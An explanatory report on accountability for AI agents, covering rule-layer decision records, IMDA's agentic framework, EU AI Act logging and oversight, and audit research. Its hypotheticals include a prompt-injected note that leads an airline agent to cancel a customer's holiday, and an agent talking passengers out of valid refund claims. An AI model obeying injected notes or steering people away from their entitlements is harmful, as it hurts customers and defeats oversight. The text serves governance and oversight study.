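Suppose the airline's agent tries to cancel the ticket of a passenger who has already flown to Lisbon. The software that checks the call could save this record:

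```
time      5 October 2026, 14:03
agent     service-agent-7, acting for customer 4821
request   cancel_ticket(ticket_id = 90317)
rule      no cancellation after first departure, version 4
facts     flight 1: scheduled departure 2 October, 09:40
          flight 2: scheduled departure 9 October, 17:15
source    booking database
verdict   refused
owner     head of refunds policy
```

This fully explains the refusal. The rule forbids cancellation once any flight has departed, and the first departure time had passed. Anyone with version 4 of the rule can run it on the same facts and get the same verdict. They can also change one fact to see whether the verdict changes. For example, the rule would allow the cancellation if neither flight had departed.

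A reviewer can also use the record to find a mistake, such as refusing a refund to a passenger whose flight the airline had cancelled. The airline can then search for every other refusal under version 4 that involved a cancelled flight, and refund passengers who never complained.

The line that identifies the agent also matters, because if ten agents share one account, an investigator can't tell which of them requested the cancellation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Companies should also record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

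### Why the model made the request

The record is much less useful for explaining the model's behaviour.

| Question | What an investigator can learn from the record |
|---|---|
| Why did the software refuse? | The rule, its version and the facts that triggered it |
| Who is responsible for the rule? | The owner's position |
| Were the facts correct? | Only where they came from |
| Why did the model request a cancellation? | Nothing |
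| Why didn't it offer a later return flight instead? | Nothing |

This is a bigger problem when the rules allow an action. When the injected note leads the agent to cancel next week's holiday, the record shows that the customer owned the ticket and hadn't flown, so the rules permitted the cancellation. The record is accurate, but the customer can't learn from it why the agent cancelled a trip she wanted. With a default-deny engine, the airline can at least name the rule that permitted the call. In a system like AgentSpec, which allows anything that triggers no rule, the record might show only that no rule applied.

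The airline could add the model's written reasoning to each record. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, but a case study in its framework relies on it. Dayos, a company that automates business software, lets an agent handle simple IT requests such as password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample of the agent's reasoning. The reviewer should also compare each request with what the agent did, since plausible reasoning can accompany a wrong action.

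Labels on data can narrow the search for a cause. CaMeL tracks individual values, so a record could show that an email address came from Monday's meeting notes. FIDES is less precise because its labels cover the whole context. If the airline recorded sources as FIDES does and the agent had read forty documents, the investigator would have forty possible causes and would need to rerun the task without each one in turn.

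The rule layer also produces no record when the model doesn't call a tool. If the agent talks a passenger out of a valid claim, the refund tool never runs. Records of goodwill payments would show who received money but not who asked and got nothing. An auditor who suspected the agent of turning down people who write in poor English would also need to read the conversations.

Those conversations contain far more personal information than the decision record. Jenkins and colleagues suggest different retention rules for routine conversations and for evidence that regulators may need. The airline could keep decision records for years and delete most transcripts after a few months, but it would then lose the context needed to replay a run.

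### A standard for auditors

Jenkins and colleagues argue that a company can't measure compliance or attribute fault until it has defined what counts as a breach. An instruction to "be fair about refunds" gives an auditor very little to test. With a rule against cancelling flown tickets, the auditor can compare the policy managers approved, the code engineers wrote and the records of what the code did.

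This comparison can also show who made a mistake. If the policy refers to flown tickets but the code checks only the scheduled departure time, the engineers translated the policy badly. If the policy requires staff to refuse stranded passengers, whoever approved it is at fault. IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities in a similar way, with senior leaders setting an agent's permitted uses and product teams building and testing the agent.

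The auditor needs the version of the code that ran. Jenkins and colleagues point out that software documentation often becomes obsolete or contradicts the program it describes. A policy manual may therefore misdescribe what the agent could do on the day of an incident.

A clean audit can also inspire too much confidence. Some of an airline's requirements are hard to write as rules. If the airline encoded all the others, it could truthfully report that its agent never broke an encoded rule, even though nobody had checked whether the agent met the remaining requirements.

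Records also achieve little unless somebody acts on them. Jenkins and colleagues don't count logs and explanations alone as compliance, because people must also have duties and the power to intervene. A record of 500 wrongful refusals doesn't help the passengers if the head of refunds policy never reads it.

### Who takes the blame

When a record names the airline as the author of a rule, the airline's suppliers can use the record to shift blame to it. After the agent cancels a holiday, the developer can argue that the airline's policy allowed the cancellation. This is partly fair, since the airline chose to give the agent the tool. But the airline couldn't inspect the model's training, and a missing rule doesn't excuse a developer who knew that the agent often obeyed injected notes.

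IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee the agent, accountable for the agent's actions. It advises deployers to settle obligations in contracts, ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls, and narrow the agent's use if those features are missing. A large airline can negotiate such terms, but a small travel agency will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

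The law may put some responsibility back on suppliers. Jenkins and colleagues note that the revised EU Product Liability Directive can treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer may be liable without being at fault. However, the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't help a customer who lost a holiday.

Blame can also fall on the employee who approved an action. If a clerk reviews 300 requests in a day and one is harmful, the record will include her approval, but perhaps not the fact that she had ten seconds to decide. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because low rejection rates and short response times may indicate careless approval. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes good requests. The airline could check which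 explanation is right by occasionally adding a harmless test request that the clerk ought to reject.

Companies may also try to pass some responsibility to customers. The January version of IMDA's framework suggests defining users' responsibilities, for instance by asking them to double-check everything an agent tells them. A link to the correct rule didn't protect Air Canada, and such a request may not protect a company in court either.

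### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties on records and oversight apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

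Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

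Nugteren points out that many agents will remain outside the high-risk category even then. The airline's cancellation agent would probably be one of them, so Article 12 wouldn't require the airline to keep the record shown above. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would still require the airline to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully and fairly.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 requires deterministic controls. A company could log events from an agent that has no rule layer. A rule layer also can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the Act requires oversight by people. The technical standards for the Act, still in preparation, could be more specific.

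The Act's reporting system also has gaps when an incident involves several companies. Nugteren explains that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each provider reports only from its own logs, so no authority receives a complete account. Nugteren recommends verifiable identifiers for agents and logs that let investigators reconstruct how agents interacted. If the airline's agent passed a refund to another company's agent, the identifiers would help an investigator match the two companies' records.

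### Singapore's preference for deterministic limits

Singapore's framework comes closer to recommending a rule layer. The January version advised companies to give agents only the tools they need, but didn't compare rules with other kinds of control. IMDA added a comparison in May, in a revision that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

The revised framework advises companies to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits". For example, a company should block an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the model not to use it. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, the company should build the steps into the workflow. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. It also accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks that are hard to define in rules, such as harmful content.

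Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary |
| Records | Automatic logs of events | Logs of agents' actions, with priority for high-risk ones |
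| Human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, with audits of the approvals |
| Deterministic limits | No requirement | A general preference, with exceptions |

### Do records help investigators find causes?

One of the case studies in IMDA's framework describes an unusually thorough set of records. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll:

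1. The human resources director issues a digital credential that defines which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment.
2. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.
3. The system records each step, including blocked actions, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The agent works with reference numbers and never receives employees' salaries or bank details, so a log of its context wouldn't contain them. The arrangement also identifies who authorised each payroll run. But Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study doesn't measure whether the log has helped anyone investigate an error. A tamper-proof log also can't correct a payment limit that the director set too high.

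Research papers also recommend records without testing how useful they are. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) adds accountability to the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and includes audit trails and provenance tracking among its controls. Its evaluation matches the framework's layers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This shows that the framework proposes a control for each type of attack the paper lists, but it doesn't show whether the controls help investigators.

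The experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant because fuller records clearly helped a model find the decisive step, though the model still missed it in most cases.

Nugteren uses earlier results to argue that providers can't diagnose failures between agents on their own. In the first tests on Who&When, the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Nugteren describes this as the difficulty investigators face with full access to logs, but the Who&When logs left out what the agents had read. The results therefore support keeping fuller records more than they support giving up on diagnosis.

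None of these works measured how much a rule layer's decision records help human investigators. An experiment could give people the same incidents with and without the records, then compare how quickly and accurately they find the causes. Jenkins and colleagues also propose testing whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The record of the Lisbon ticket would probably pass this test for a passenger who wants to know why the airline refused to cancel, but a similar record wouldn't pass it for the customer whose holiday the agent cancelled because of a note.
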